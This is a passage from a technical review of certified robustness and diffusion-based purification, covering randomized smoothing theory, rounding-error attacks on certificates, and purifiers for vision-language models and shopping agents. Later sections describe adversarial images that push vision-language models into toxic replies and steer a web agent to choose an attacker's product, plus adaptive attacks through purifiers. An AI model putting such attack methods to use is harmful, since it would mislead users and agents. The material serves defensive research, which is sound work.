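A diffusion model can also classify images itself, by testing which label helps it most to predict the noise. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives guarantees for such a classifier in two ways. The first uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the image changes, and needs no vote over noisy copies. If no class probability changes by more than L per unit of ℓ2 distance and the top label leads by a margin m, the label is safe within a distance of m/(2L).

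The second certificate uses randomized smoothing and gives larger radii. The original diffusion classifier estimates how probable a clean image is under each label, but smoothing requires classifying noisy copies. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* therefore derives lower bounds on the probability of an image at any noise level. A classifier built on these bounds can label noisy copies directly, without a separate denoiser or classifier. The noise level stays fixed, and the smoothing theorem applies as before.

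The work reports substantial improvements in certified robustness and running time. Running time matters because smoothing repeats the label comparison for each of thousands of noisy copies.

### Guided denoising with a limited budget

The methods so far look at the input once, through noise of a fixed strength, and can do anything afterwards with what they saw. The adaptive method of Shpilevskiy and colleagues, called ADDS, looks many times. It starts from pure noise, as if generating a new picture. At each denoising step it takes the diffusion model's current guess x̂ at the clean image and moves it towards the input x:

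x̂ ← x̂ + s · (x − x̂)

with s set to 0.8 or 0.9. The step then adds its usual random noise, so every look at the input is a noisy one.

The purifier GDMP used a similar pull, and there it helped the perturbation to return. ADDS keeps count of how much each look reveals, using differential privacy, which measures how far a change in the input can alter the distribution of outputs. Looks through independent noise of strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on together reveal as much as one look with noise σ, where

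1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two looks through noise of 1.41 count as one look through noise of 1.0. A privacy filter fixes the total privacy loss in advance and deducts each look's loss from it, separately for every pixel value. The accounting remains valid even when the loss from a look depends on earlier results. When the total is used up, ADDS stops using the input and finishes the picture from what it has. The certified radius then follows from the same formula as in ordinary smoothing.

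The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0 on the same 250 ImageNet images. This is the share of images that are labeled correctly with a certified radius greater than 0.

| Method | σ = 1.0 (%) | σ = 1.5 (%) | σ = 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| ADDS, one-shot finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

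ADDS improves on one-shot denoising only at the two higher noise levels, where it beats DensePure by three images at one level and two at the other. At larger radii, the basic single-vote version lost most of its small advantage over one-shot denoising. The version in the last row makes a single call after the budget runs out and needs no voting, so it gets most of the benefit with at most 20 or so network calls per draw.

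The printed algorithm for ADDS starts each pixel's budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1.0. At σ = 2.0, the printed budget is twice what the proof allows, and using it would make the stated radii too large. This may only be a misprint, but it needs checking because it concerns the noise levels at which ADDS does better.

### Choosing a noise level for each image

The best σ differs from image to image, but using a simple rule to choose it for each image can make the certificate false. The theorem applies only when the votes before and after an attack use the same σ, so it doesn't cover a perturbation that also changes the choice of σ. Jeong and Shin mention several early schemes whose certificates later turned out to be invalid for reasons of this kind.

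Their own method, multi-scale smoothing, first takes a vote at the largest σ, usually 1.0, and accepts the top label if more than half of the noisy copies agree. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5 and then 0.25, and abstains if none of them produces a majority. All three stages use the same diffusion model.

The proof must show that the stage that produced the final label still returns it under perturbation, and that no earlier stage returns a different label. The certified radius is therefore the smallest distance at which either condition could fail. Suppose that no label has a majority at σ = 1.0 and the most common wrong label has 30% of the vote. An attacker needs a perturbation of at least 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52 to raise that label to one half. If the stage at σ = 0.25 then returns the right label on 99% of copies, its own radius is 0.58. The cascade's certified radius is 0.52, provided that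 the middle stage's limit is no smaller.

A confident mistake at the first stage stops the cascade before the more accurate stages run. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model. One loss trains it to produce denoised images that the classifier labels correctly. Another applies when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label. It pushes their predictions apart, which makes the stage more likely to pass the image on.

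On ImageNet with a ViT classifier, smoothing with σ = 1.0 alone gave 30.6% certified accuracy at radius 0, 25.8% at 0.5 and 12.6% at 2.0. The cascade raised these to 69.0%, 42.4% and 14.6%, and fine-tuning changed them to 72.5%, 44.0% and 14.1%. But σ = 0.25 alone reached 61.4% at radius 0.5, so the cascade's wide range comes with much lower accuracy at small radii. Jeong and Shin consider it unfair to compare one cascade with the best of three separate classifiers, because a user would have to know which to choose. Their objection is reasonable when the defender has no particular perturbation size in mind.

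Dual randomized smoothing, which Sun and colleagues published in December 2025, uses a second network to choose σ. To keep an attacker from manipulating this choice, they smooth the second network as well. They take a vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the image and compute a certified radius within which the choice of σ can't change. They then smooth the classifier with the chosen σ and compute its radius in the ordinary way.

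The proof relies mainly on the fact that every image inside the chooser's radius gets the same σ. Within that radius, the system behaves exactly like a classifier with a fixed σ, so the usual theorem applies. The final radius is the smaller of the chooser's radius and the one the theorem gives. Each radius has a small probability of being wrong, so Sun and colleagues assign half of the permitted failure probability to each.

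Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 draws on an RTX 4090 took 22.58 seconds with the dual method, compared with 14.07 for a fixed σ. The cascade took 20.21 seconds on average, but up to 42.21 for an image that needed all three stages. The dual method also requires extra computation for training, because the chooser learns from approximate certificates for its training images at every candidate σ.

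On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report that their method improves certified accuracy over the cascade by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. Both gains are about six percentage points, from 39.15% to 45.27% and from 28.46% to 34.15%. Their ImageNet tests compare both methods with fixed noise levels.

| System | Radius 0 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) | Radius 1.5 (%) | Radius 2.0 (%) |
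|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual method beats the cascade at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but trails it by eight points at 2.0. A plain classifier with σ = 0.5 and no fine-tuning matches or beats the dual method at every radius up to 1.5. Jeong and Shin's objection does not apply to this comparison, which involves only one fixed classifier. With 10,000 draws, that classifier can't certify any radius above 1.6, so the dual method is worth the extra computation mainly for a defender who wants some certificates above that radius without losing too much accuracy below it.

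## What the certificates cover

A smoothing certificate applies to one image at a time. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier, the ideal vote over all possible noisy copies, gives the same label to every image within a stated ℓ2 distance of the original. A correct certificate holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the rest of the method, and searches with any algorithm for any length of time.

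### The terms of the guarantee

The radius comes from a sample of noisy copies, so it has a small chance of being wrong. At the usual failure probability of 0.001, a defender who certifies 1,000 images should expect at most one false radius. An attacker can't raise that risk as long as the defender draws fresh noise.

Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the base classifier's output must also not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Their counterexample is a classifier that gives one label for its first million calls and another after that. A network with fixed weights meets this condition, but a customer who certifies a commercial vision service, as Salman and colleagues did, has to trust that the provider's system does not change between queries.

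A certificate can apply to a wrong label. Researchers know the correct labels of their test images, so they can count only correct predictions towards certified accuracy. A deployed system receives unlabelled images that an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker has changed a picture of a cat enough to get the label "dog", the certificate for the altered picture protects "dog", possibly with a large radius. But if the radius is 0.5 and the attacker changed the picture by less than that, the original also gets the label "dog", so the attack did not cause the error.

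The guarantee also doesn't cover a prediction from a single noisy copy. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies of an image get the right label, which gives a radius of 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.4 could lower that share to 77%. The vote would still return the right label, but a system that classifies one noisy copy would be wrong up to 23% of the time, and an attacker with ten attempts would have up to a 93% chance of succeeding at least once.

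### Converting the radii

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are hard to compare with the certified radii, which are measured in ℓ2. The table gives the ℓ2 length of several changes to an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Change | Length on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | Length on ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
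| Every value by 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Every value by 5% of the full range | 2.8 | 19 |
| A square a tenth as wide as the picture, from black to white | 5.2 | 38 |

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If a perturbation changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 0.33/255 per value. Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255, so this certificate does not cover a one-step change to every value. It does cover a one-step change to any 16,256 values, about 11% of the total, or a four-step change to any 1,016.

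Carlini and colleagues report ImageNet results up to a radius of 3.0, where they certified only 13.1% of images. That radius corresponds to 2.0/255 per value, half the usual ℓ∞ budget.

A given radius covers a larger change per value on small images. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3/255 to every value, and a radius of 1.74 covers the whole 8/255 budget. Voráček and Hein evaluated a ResNet-110 trained for smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 18.2% at radius 1.5 and 11.2% at radius 2.0, so the figure at 1.74 must lie between them. That classifier can therefore guarantee a correct prediction against every 8/255 perturbation, but for fewer than one in five of the images.

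### Patches, rotations and lighting

Changes that people barely notice, or notice and ignore, can have a large ℓ2 length. Brightening an ImageNet picture by 5% of the full range is a change of length 19, but with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 draws, no certified radius can exceed 3.81. A sticker can also far exceed this limit, since repainting a square a tenth as wide as the picture can be a change of length 38.

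Rotating a picture or shifting it sideways moves every edge in it, so the length of the change depends on the picture. If a one-pixel shift typically changes the values by 0.05, the length of the change on ImageNet is about 19, the same as for the brightening. On a plain background, the shift would change almost nothing.

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with smooth, image-wide perturbations that probably also lie outside the certified radii. They do not report the perturbations' ℓ2 length, but a change that typically alters each value by 2/255 has a length of 3.0 on ImageNet.

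A smoothed classifier may still handle all these changes correctly, but the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the radius, so an evaluator would have to test them with attacks, as for any other defense. Certificates can also use other measures of distance. Voráček and Hein mention research on perceptual metrics and on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across one picture to turn it into another. A defender who expects stickers or rotations needs a certificate designed for those changes.

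### A vote over DiffPure runs

Purification and smoothing are closely related. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the image and scales down the pixel values, just as Carlini and colleagues do before their one-shot denoising. All later steps, including the random denoising and the classification, depend on the original image only through this noisy copy. A majority vote over DiffPure runs is therefore a smoothed classifier with a random base classifier, and a defender can certify it.

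The certificates would be small because DiffPure adds little noise. Nie and colleagues use a linear noise schedule. With the usual endpoints, the same ones Ho and colleagues use, a purification timestep of t* = 0.1 gives a σ of 0.34 on the diffusion model's scale, or 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest radius that 100,000 draws could certify in each of DiffPure's main tests if every draw gave the same label.

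| Test | t* | σ | Largest certifiable radius | Length of a full-budget perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 6.1 |

For the ℓ2 budget, 100,000 draws are slightly too few, but about 150,000 unanimous draws would be enough. Covering the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 means certifying a radius of 1.74, which would take around 10²⁵ draws at this noise level, so the defender would have to add more noise instead. With 100,000 draws, t* would need to be at least 0.24, and Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls steadily as t* rises.

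Majority voting, as Kassis and colleagues tested it, gives much weaker certificates. If ten draws all agree, the label's true share of the vote is probably above only 50.1%, which gives a radius of about 0.0005. If 128 draws all agree, the radius is 0.28. Kassis and colleagues' attacks reduced the accuracy of such votes to between 39% and 48% at 8/255. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the perturbations can be much longer than any radius these votes could certify.

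The theorem is harder to apply to some other purifiers. GDMP and NADD use the input again during denoising, which reveals more about it than the first noisy copy does. A defender would have to account for the information revealed by each use, as Shpilevskiy and colleagues do in their guided method. Lee and Kim's gradual schedule has no such guidance, but its first round adds noise only up to step 30. If that round's noise is treated as the smoothing noise, σ is about 0.055 and the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify is 0.21. The later rounds add more noise, but under the standard theorem this does not increase the certified radius.

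### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink as images grow

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers any perturbation that changes each value in the image by at most R/√d, where d is the number of values. Going from a 32 × 32 to a 224 × 224 image multiplies d by 49, so the same radius allows one seventh as much change per value. Cohen and colleagues left open whether another type of noise could avoid this loss, and work published in 2020 largely ruled that out.

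Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that gives ℓp robustness of radius r for every base classifier, where p is greater than 2. They prove that for 99% of the values the average squared noise must be at least

C · d^(1 − 2/p) · r² · (1 − m)/m²

where C is a constant and m is the top label's lead over the runner-up. For ℓ∞ budgets, p is infinite and the exponent is 1. For a fixed lead, the noise variance then grows in proportion to the number of values. Pixel values have a fixed range, so Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise eventually drowns out the picture and leaves the smoothed classifier useless.

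*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) covers noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. With such noise, the guarantee depends on the image dimension d in much the same way as with Gaussian noise, even for ℓp norms with p greater than 2. Changing the distribution can therefore improve the guarantee by a constant factor but can't remove its dependence on image size.

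It is less certain that the required noise makes a classifier useless, because large images contain redundant information. If each pixel of a 32 × 32 picture becomes a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels, the noise needed for a given ℓ∞ guarantee rises sevenfold, but averaging over each block reduces the noise sevenfold, so classification is no harder than before. Cohen and colleagues had made a similar argument for higher resolution. Real photographs are only partly redundant, and the theorems do not establish how much of the loss a good denoiser can recover.

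Current results on ImageNet are nonetheless discouraging. Covering 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, so σ must be at least 1.6 even if all 100,000 draws agree, and 2.6 if 99% agree. At σ = 2.0, the best method in Shpilevskiy and colleagues' tests certified only 32% of images at radius 0, far below the required 6.1.

These limits apply to certificates that use only the vote. A proof that also uses the network's internal structure could do better. Voráček and Hein list methods that bound how fast each layer's output can change, or that track a simplified range of possible outputs through the network. They wrote in 2022 that smoothing was still the only approach that scaled to ImageNet.

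### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, and they searched for adversarial images between the true radius and the computed one. Their attack finds the shortest direction to the decision boundary, places a perturbation at the edge of the certified radius, and then tries thousands of neighbouring perturbations that differ only in their last digits.

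Jin and colleagues tested this mostly on small models. Their attack succeeded against about half of a set of random linear classifiers when they computed the perturbation's length with ordinary rounding, and against about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length. On handwritten digits, it broke up to 21.11% of randomized smoothing certificates, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%. The high rate is surprising because a smoothing radius already includes a margin for sampling error that is usually far larger than a rounding error.

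Voráček and Hein found a more basic problem, which is that rounding errors can make a certificate false. In their simplest example, the classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic the label would always be 1, but on a computer each operation can lose a number's last digits. When x is a noisy copy of 210/255, the computer has already rounded it in a compatible way, and the test succeeds practically every time. When x is a noisy copy of 0, it succeeds only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, smoothing certifies label 1 within a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, even though the point 0, which is only 0.82 away, gets the other label.

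Voráček and Hein applied the same trick to CIFAR-10 images by building a classifier that runs the test on every value in an image. At σ = 1.0, smoothing certified a radius of 3.81. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by 1/255, a perturbation of length 0.09, lowered the share of votes for the certified class from nearly 100% to 20% or less.

The theorem fails here because rounding destroys the overlap between the noisy copies of nearby images. Each image leaves a faint pattern in the last digits of its copies. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein can find another image within 2/255 such that a noisy copy of the first has at most a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the second. A classifier that uses the last digits can therefore treat the two images completely differently.

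An ordinary network is unlikely to learn such a rule, but a dishonest company could build one. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. It gets certificates of radius 3 for all of the first 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial image within distance 1. A company could combine this classifier with a normal network so that the trick applies only near known test images. Voráček and Hein compare this to car makers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

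Their repair has three parts:

1. Round every noisy image to whole steps of 1/255 before the network reads it, which removes the tell-tale digits. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.
2. Draw the rounded noisy values directly from their exact probabilities, using random integers, so that no floating-point addition takes place.
3. Generate the noise for 100,000 copies once and reuse it for every image.

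Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with reused noise instead of 9.82, and 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image. Reuse is safe only if nobody can adapt the classifier or the images to the stored noise, because the confidence bound assumes the noise samples are independent of both.

In the single-number example, the repaired method correctly certified a radius of only 0.6. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius. Rounding has therefore probably not distorted the published results for denoised smoothing, although confirming this would require recertifying those models. The same repair should work for denoised smoothing because the denoiser is part of the base classifier.

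Jin and colleagues propose a different fix for certificates computed from a formula. They replace each number in the calculation with an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value, then report the lower end of the final interval as the radius. This reduced the attack's success against random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the error exceeds 0.1 for some linear classifiers.

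### The cost of a certificate

Carlini and colleagues denoised and classified 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 GPU. At that speed, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks for each noise level.

For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image when processing 32 at a time. This could mean 1.5 seconds for the whole batch, in which case 10,000 copies take just under eight minutes, or 1.5 seconds for each copy, which adds up to more than four hours. The shorter time is more plausible because Zhang and colleagues measured a little over nine minutes for the same number of copies with a smaller classifier. At just under eight minutes per image, certifying 1,000 ImageNet images would take between five and six days.

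Certifying a vote over DiffPure runs would be much slower. Kassis and colleagues purified 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image in 26.53 seconds on an A100. At that rate, purifying 100,000 copies of one image would take almost six hours.

A defender needs to compute certified accuracy on a test set only once for each model. The deployed system can then classify each input by a vote over 100 noisy copies. With one-shot denoising, this takes 100 calls to the diffusion model, compared with 150 for a single DiffPure purification on ImageNet. Certifying a large radius for a particular image still takes thousands of copies.

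### Whether a small guarantee is worth having

Kassis and colleagues argue that certificates are impractical because the guarantees hold only for small ℓ2 perturbations, computing them takes too much computation, and an attacker can exceed the certified radius without visibly changing the image. Shpilevskiy and colleagues, who work on certificates themselves, concede that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

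The conversions above largely support the objection about size, especially on ImageNet. The objection about computation is weaker for systems that certify a test set once and then classify with fewer noisy copies of each image.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about how people understand the word "guaranteed". They argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods. A reader may, for example, take a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet as protection against invisible changes in general, although the radius of 0.5 does not cover a one-step change to every value.

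*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates on the grounds that resistance to small ℓp perturbations is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. A model that fails against tiny changes is unsafe whatever else it can withstand, and a certificate establishes this resistance without an endless contest between attacks and defenses. The paper also argues that there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. In practice, smoothing still has this trade-off, because the noise needed for larger radii considerably lowers accuracy on clean images.

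The history of purification supports the argument about endless contests between attacks and defenses well. For example, MimicDiffusion lost most of its reported robustness once Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients. No new attack can reduce a correct certified accuracy.

When the budget is small, this permanence can require giving up little accuracy. With WideResNet-28-10 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack has ranged from 64% to 79%, and a future attack could lower it further. With the same type of classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images, or 63.8% after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, which nearly matches DiffPure's accuracy under the strongest attack so far.

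## Purifiers for vision-language models, agents and unfamiliar imagery, 2024 to 2026

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written instruction and answers in text. Its vision encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model processes together with the instruction. A purifier can clean the picture before it reaches the encoder, as it does for a classifier.

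Small details matter more for vision-language models than for classifiers. A diffusion model can redraw a dog's fur without changing the label "dog", but redrawing two letters on a sign can change the answer to a question about it. Attackers also have more possible goals, such as producing a particular false caption or a reply that the developers trained the model not to give. Some models work as agents, which act on what they read, for example by choosing a product on a web page. Their decisions often depend on one small part of a large screenshot, and strangers supply much of the content.

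### DiffPure-VLM and toxic replies

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, studied images that push a model into writing toxic text. They used 1,200 prompts that tend to provoke such text and counted a reply as toxic if an automatic toxicity filter scored it above 0.5. Even adding random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a harmless image raised MiniGPT-4's share of toxic replies from 34.8% to 44.1%.

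A purifier that leaves noise behind could therefore cause harm itself. To address this, DiffPure-VLM fine-tunes the vision encoder on noisy images and examples of safe replies, then purifies each input image using DiffPure with little added noise (a t* of 0.05 or 0.15) before it reaches the encoder. The table gives the share of toxic replies from the fine-tuned models when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 32/255.

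| Fine-tuned model | Harmless picture (%) | Attack picture (%) | Attack picture, purified at t* = 0.05 (%) | Attack picture, purified at t* = 0.15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

After purification, each model behaves roughly as it does with a harmless picture, though even then more than 40% of LLaVA's replies contain toxic text. On MiniGPT-4, the purifier and the fine-tuning work much better together than apart. Under attack, 59.4% of the original model's replies were toxic, compared with 45.5% with only the purifier and 53.7% with only the fine-tuning.

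According to Wang, Zuo and colleagues, this happens because light purification leaves a perturbation whose values follow a nearly Gaussian distribution, which the fine-tuned encoder tolerates. The explanation is incomplete, because a perturbation can have Gaussian values and still be adversarial, like those Liu and colleagues use to train their denoiser. The attack also targeted only the model, not the purifier, and purifiers usually do well in that setting.

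### CLIPure and DiffCAP

CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *CLIPure* (2025) purifies the picture's embedding instead of its pixels. Under AutoAttack, it reports 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from 71.7% for the best earlier defense, and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, up from 59.6%. On 13 other datasets, its average accuracy at 4/255 was about twice that of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder. *CLIPure* treats AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, but AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of several purifiers, so these results should be confirmed with attacks designed for this defense.

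Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* that CLIPure hardly helps models that generate text. They suspect this is because CLIPure purifies only the single embedding that summarizes the image, while captioning models rely mostly on the other embeddings.

Fu and colleagues' purifier, DiffCAP, works on pixels and chooses the amount of noise for each picture. It adds noise in small steps and computes the encoder's embedding after each one. Once two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and denoises the picture. Fu and colleagues set this threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures, so the method requires examples of an attack.

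The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images per test. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and TextVQA asks questions about text in photographs. The attacker knew the model but not the defense.

| Defense | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, 4/255 (CIDEr) | TextVQA, clean (%) | TextVQA, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
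| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 3.4 | 36.1 | 1.4 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

DiffPure and DiffCAP almost completely stop this attack, but they harm a model's ability to read text in images far more than its captioning. LLaVA scores 37 points on clean TextVQA images, and DiffPure lowers that by 16 points and DiffCAP by nine.

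Fu and colleagues also attacked DiffCAP with BPDA and EOT at 8/255. LLaVA's caption score fell only from 122.2 to 114.9 and its TextVQA accuracy from 25.1% to 21.7%. This is weak evidence of robustness, since BPDA had greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows the stopping rule could also look for a perturbation that keeps the image's embedding nearly unchanged when noise is added, so that DiffCAP stops almost immediately.

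### A smoothing theorem for CLIP

Fu and colleagues support DiffCAP with a guarantee that is essentially the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, rewritten in terms of diffusion time. The guarantee covers CLIP used as a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A vote over noisy copies of an attacked picture returns the right label if the perturbation is smaller than the clean picture's certified radius. That radius grows with the noise if the vote shares stay the same, so Fu and colleagues conclude that an attacked picture with enough added noise "will eventually be classified correctly".

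That conclusion requires the correct label to keep its lead at every noise level up to the end of the diffusion process. Their schedule ends at a σ of about 150, for pixel values between −1 and 1, and no real classifier could recognize an image through that much noise. In practice the lead shrinks as σ rises, so the condition may never hold for a large perturbation.

Where the theorem holds, it certifies CLIP's vote within an ℓ2 radius. It doesn't certify DiffCAP, which purifies a picture once and stops at a noise level that the attacker can influence. It also doesn't cover captions, because free text has no fixed set of labels to vote on. Fu and colleagues point out that prompting the model to choose from numbered categories can restore such a set. The certificate would then protect only the model's choice of category.

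### Web pages and photographed text

Earlier evaluations of defenses for agents had tested simple transformations such as JPEG compression, blur and noise, but no diffusion purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several diffusion purifiers on the input images of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent made a single decision in each task, either answering a TextVQA question or choosing a requested product from five on an artificial shop page of 960 × 540 pixels.

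On the shop pages, the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255. Changes that large are clearly visible, but human annotators still identified the altered products at least as accurately as the originals. Changing every value in one of these 176 × 176 photos by the full 64/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 76, about 20 times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 draws.

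The main purifier was Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds extra noise to a region chosen from the model's internal activations. Lin and colleagues mostly used a fast version, DC-4, with four network calls. The diffusion model accepts only 256 × 256 images, so DC's official code shrinks the input to fit. DC-4 instead cuts the full-resolution image into overlapping tiles, purifies each one and blends the results.

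Shrinking an image destroys small text. Reducing a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide, for example, would shrink a 20-pixel-wide letter to five pixels. On 250 TextVQA questions, the version that resized its input lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0), while DC-4 at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6).

DC-4 also used more draws in this comparison, voting over 20 purified copies while the resizing version voted over eight. When Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of only four DC-4 copies, the loss was 10.8 points. Resizing therefore accounts for at least most of the difference, but DC-4's small loss depends on many draws. It may also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the loss with resizing was 58.8 points, 32.3 more than with DC-4, so the loss with DC-4 at full resolution must have been about 26 points.

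Most of the robustness results come from 60 shop pages. To make the comparison fair, Lin and colleagues tested DC-4 against simple transformations that reduced clean accuracy by no more than DC-4 did (3.0 points). They optimized the attacks to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, as pictures on real websites must. Without a defense, the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 pages. When the attacker was unaware of the defense, the agent's accuracy was 85.0% (76.7 to 92.5) with DC-4 and 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) with the best matched transformation, JPEG at quality 60. In a similar test on 273 other pages, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%.

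Heavier compression narrows the gap, but at a higher price. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

Against the full set of unaware attacks, robust accuracy was 84.2% without DC's special region and 87.5% with it, a difference within sampling error. Purifiers that estimate from the input how much noise to add did worse than those that add a fixed amount. SSNI had a robust accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed level with the same clean accuracy. DiffCAP reached 30.0%, and four other versions of its stopping rule reached between 28.3% and 35.0%. Lin and colleagues traced SSNI's weakness to smooth perturbations, which its estimator can't distinguish from ordinary picture content.

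Purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent's decision depends on those photos.

### Attacks through the purifier on shop pages

The 85.0% in the paper's abstract applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. Lin and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with exact gradients through every denoising call, using 60 steps and two noise draws per step. The table gives their accuracy figures for both attackers, with 95% intervals for the adaptive one.

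| Defense | Adaptive attacker (%) | 95% interval | Unaware attacker (%) | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 57.5 | 45.0 to 70.0 | 87.5 | 60 |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the region | 80.8 | 70.8 to 90.0 | 89.2 | 60 |
| Fixed noise level, t* = 0.2 | 50.8 | 38.3 to 63.3 | 85.0 | 60 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 8.3 | 1.7 to 16.7 | 40.0 | 60 |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 12.1 | 5.0 to 20.0 | 39.6 | 60 |
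| SSNI | 30.0 | 10.0 to 50.0 | 45.0 | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 10.0 | 0.0 to 25.0 | 25.0 | 20 |

DC-4 starts from 87.5% here because the unaware attacker can choose from eight perturbations per page, not only the three that Lin and colleagues hardened against web processing. Giving the attacker more options shouldn't help the defense, so the 2.5-point rise is probably due to random draws.

DC-4 loses 30 points when the attacker knows the purifier, but it remains far ahead of JPEG. The version with more noise loses only about eight points, though it lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. That would be a good trade if the added robustness were real, but the attack is too weak to establish that.

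On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps were too few. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. But both starting figures are far above the 60-page results in the table, which suggests that the check used unusually easy pages or only part of the attack. It is thus little evidence of whether a longer attack would lower the 57.5%, and Lin and colleagues did not report this check for the version with more noise.

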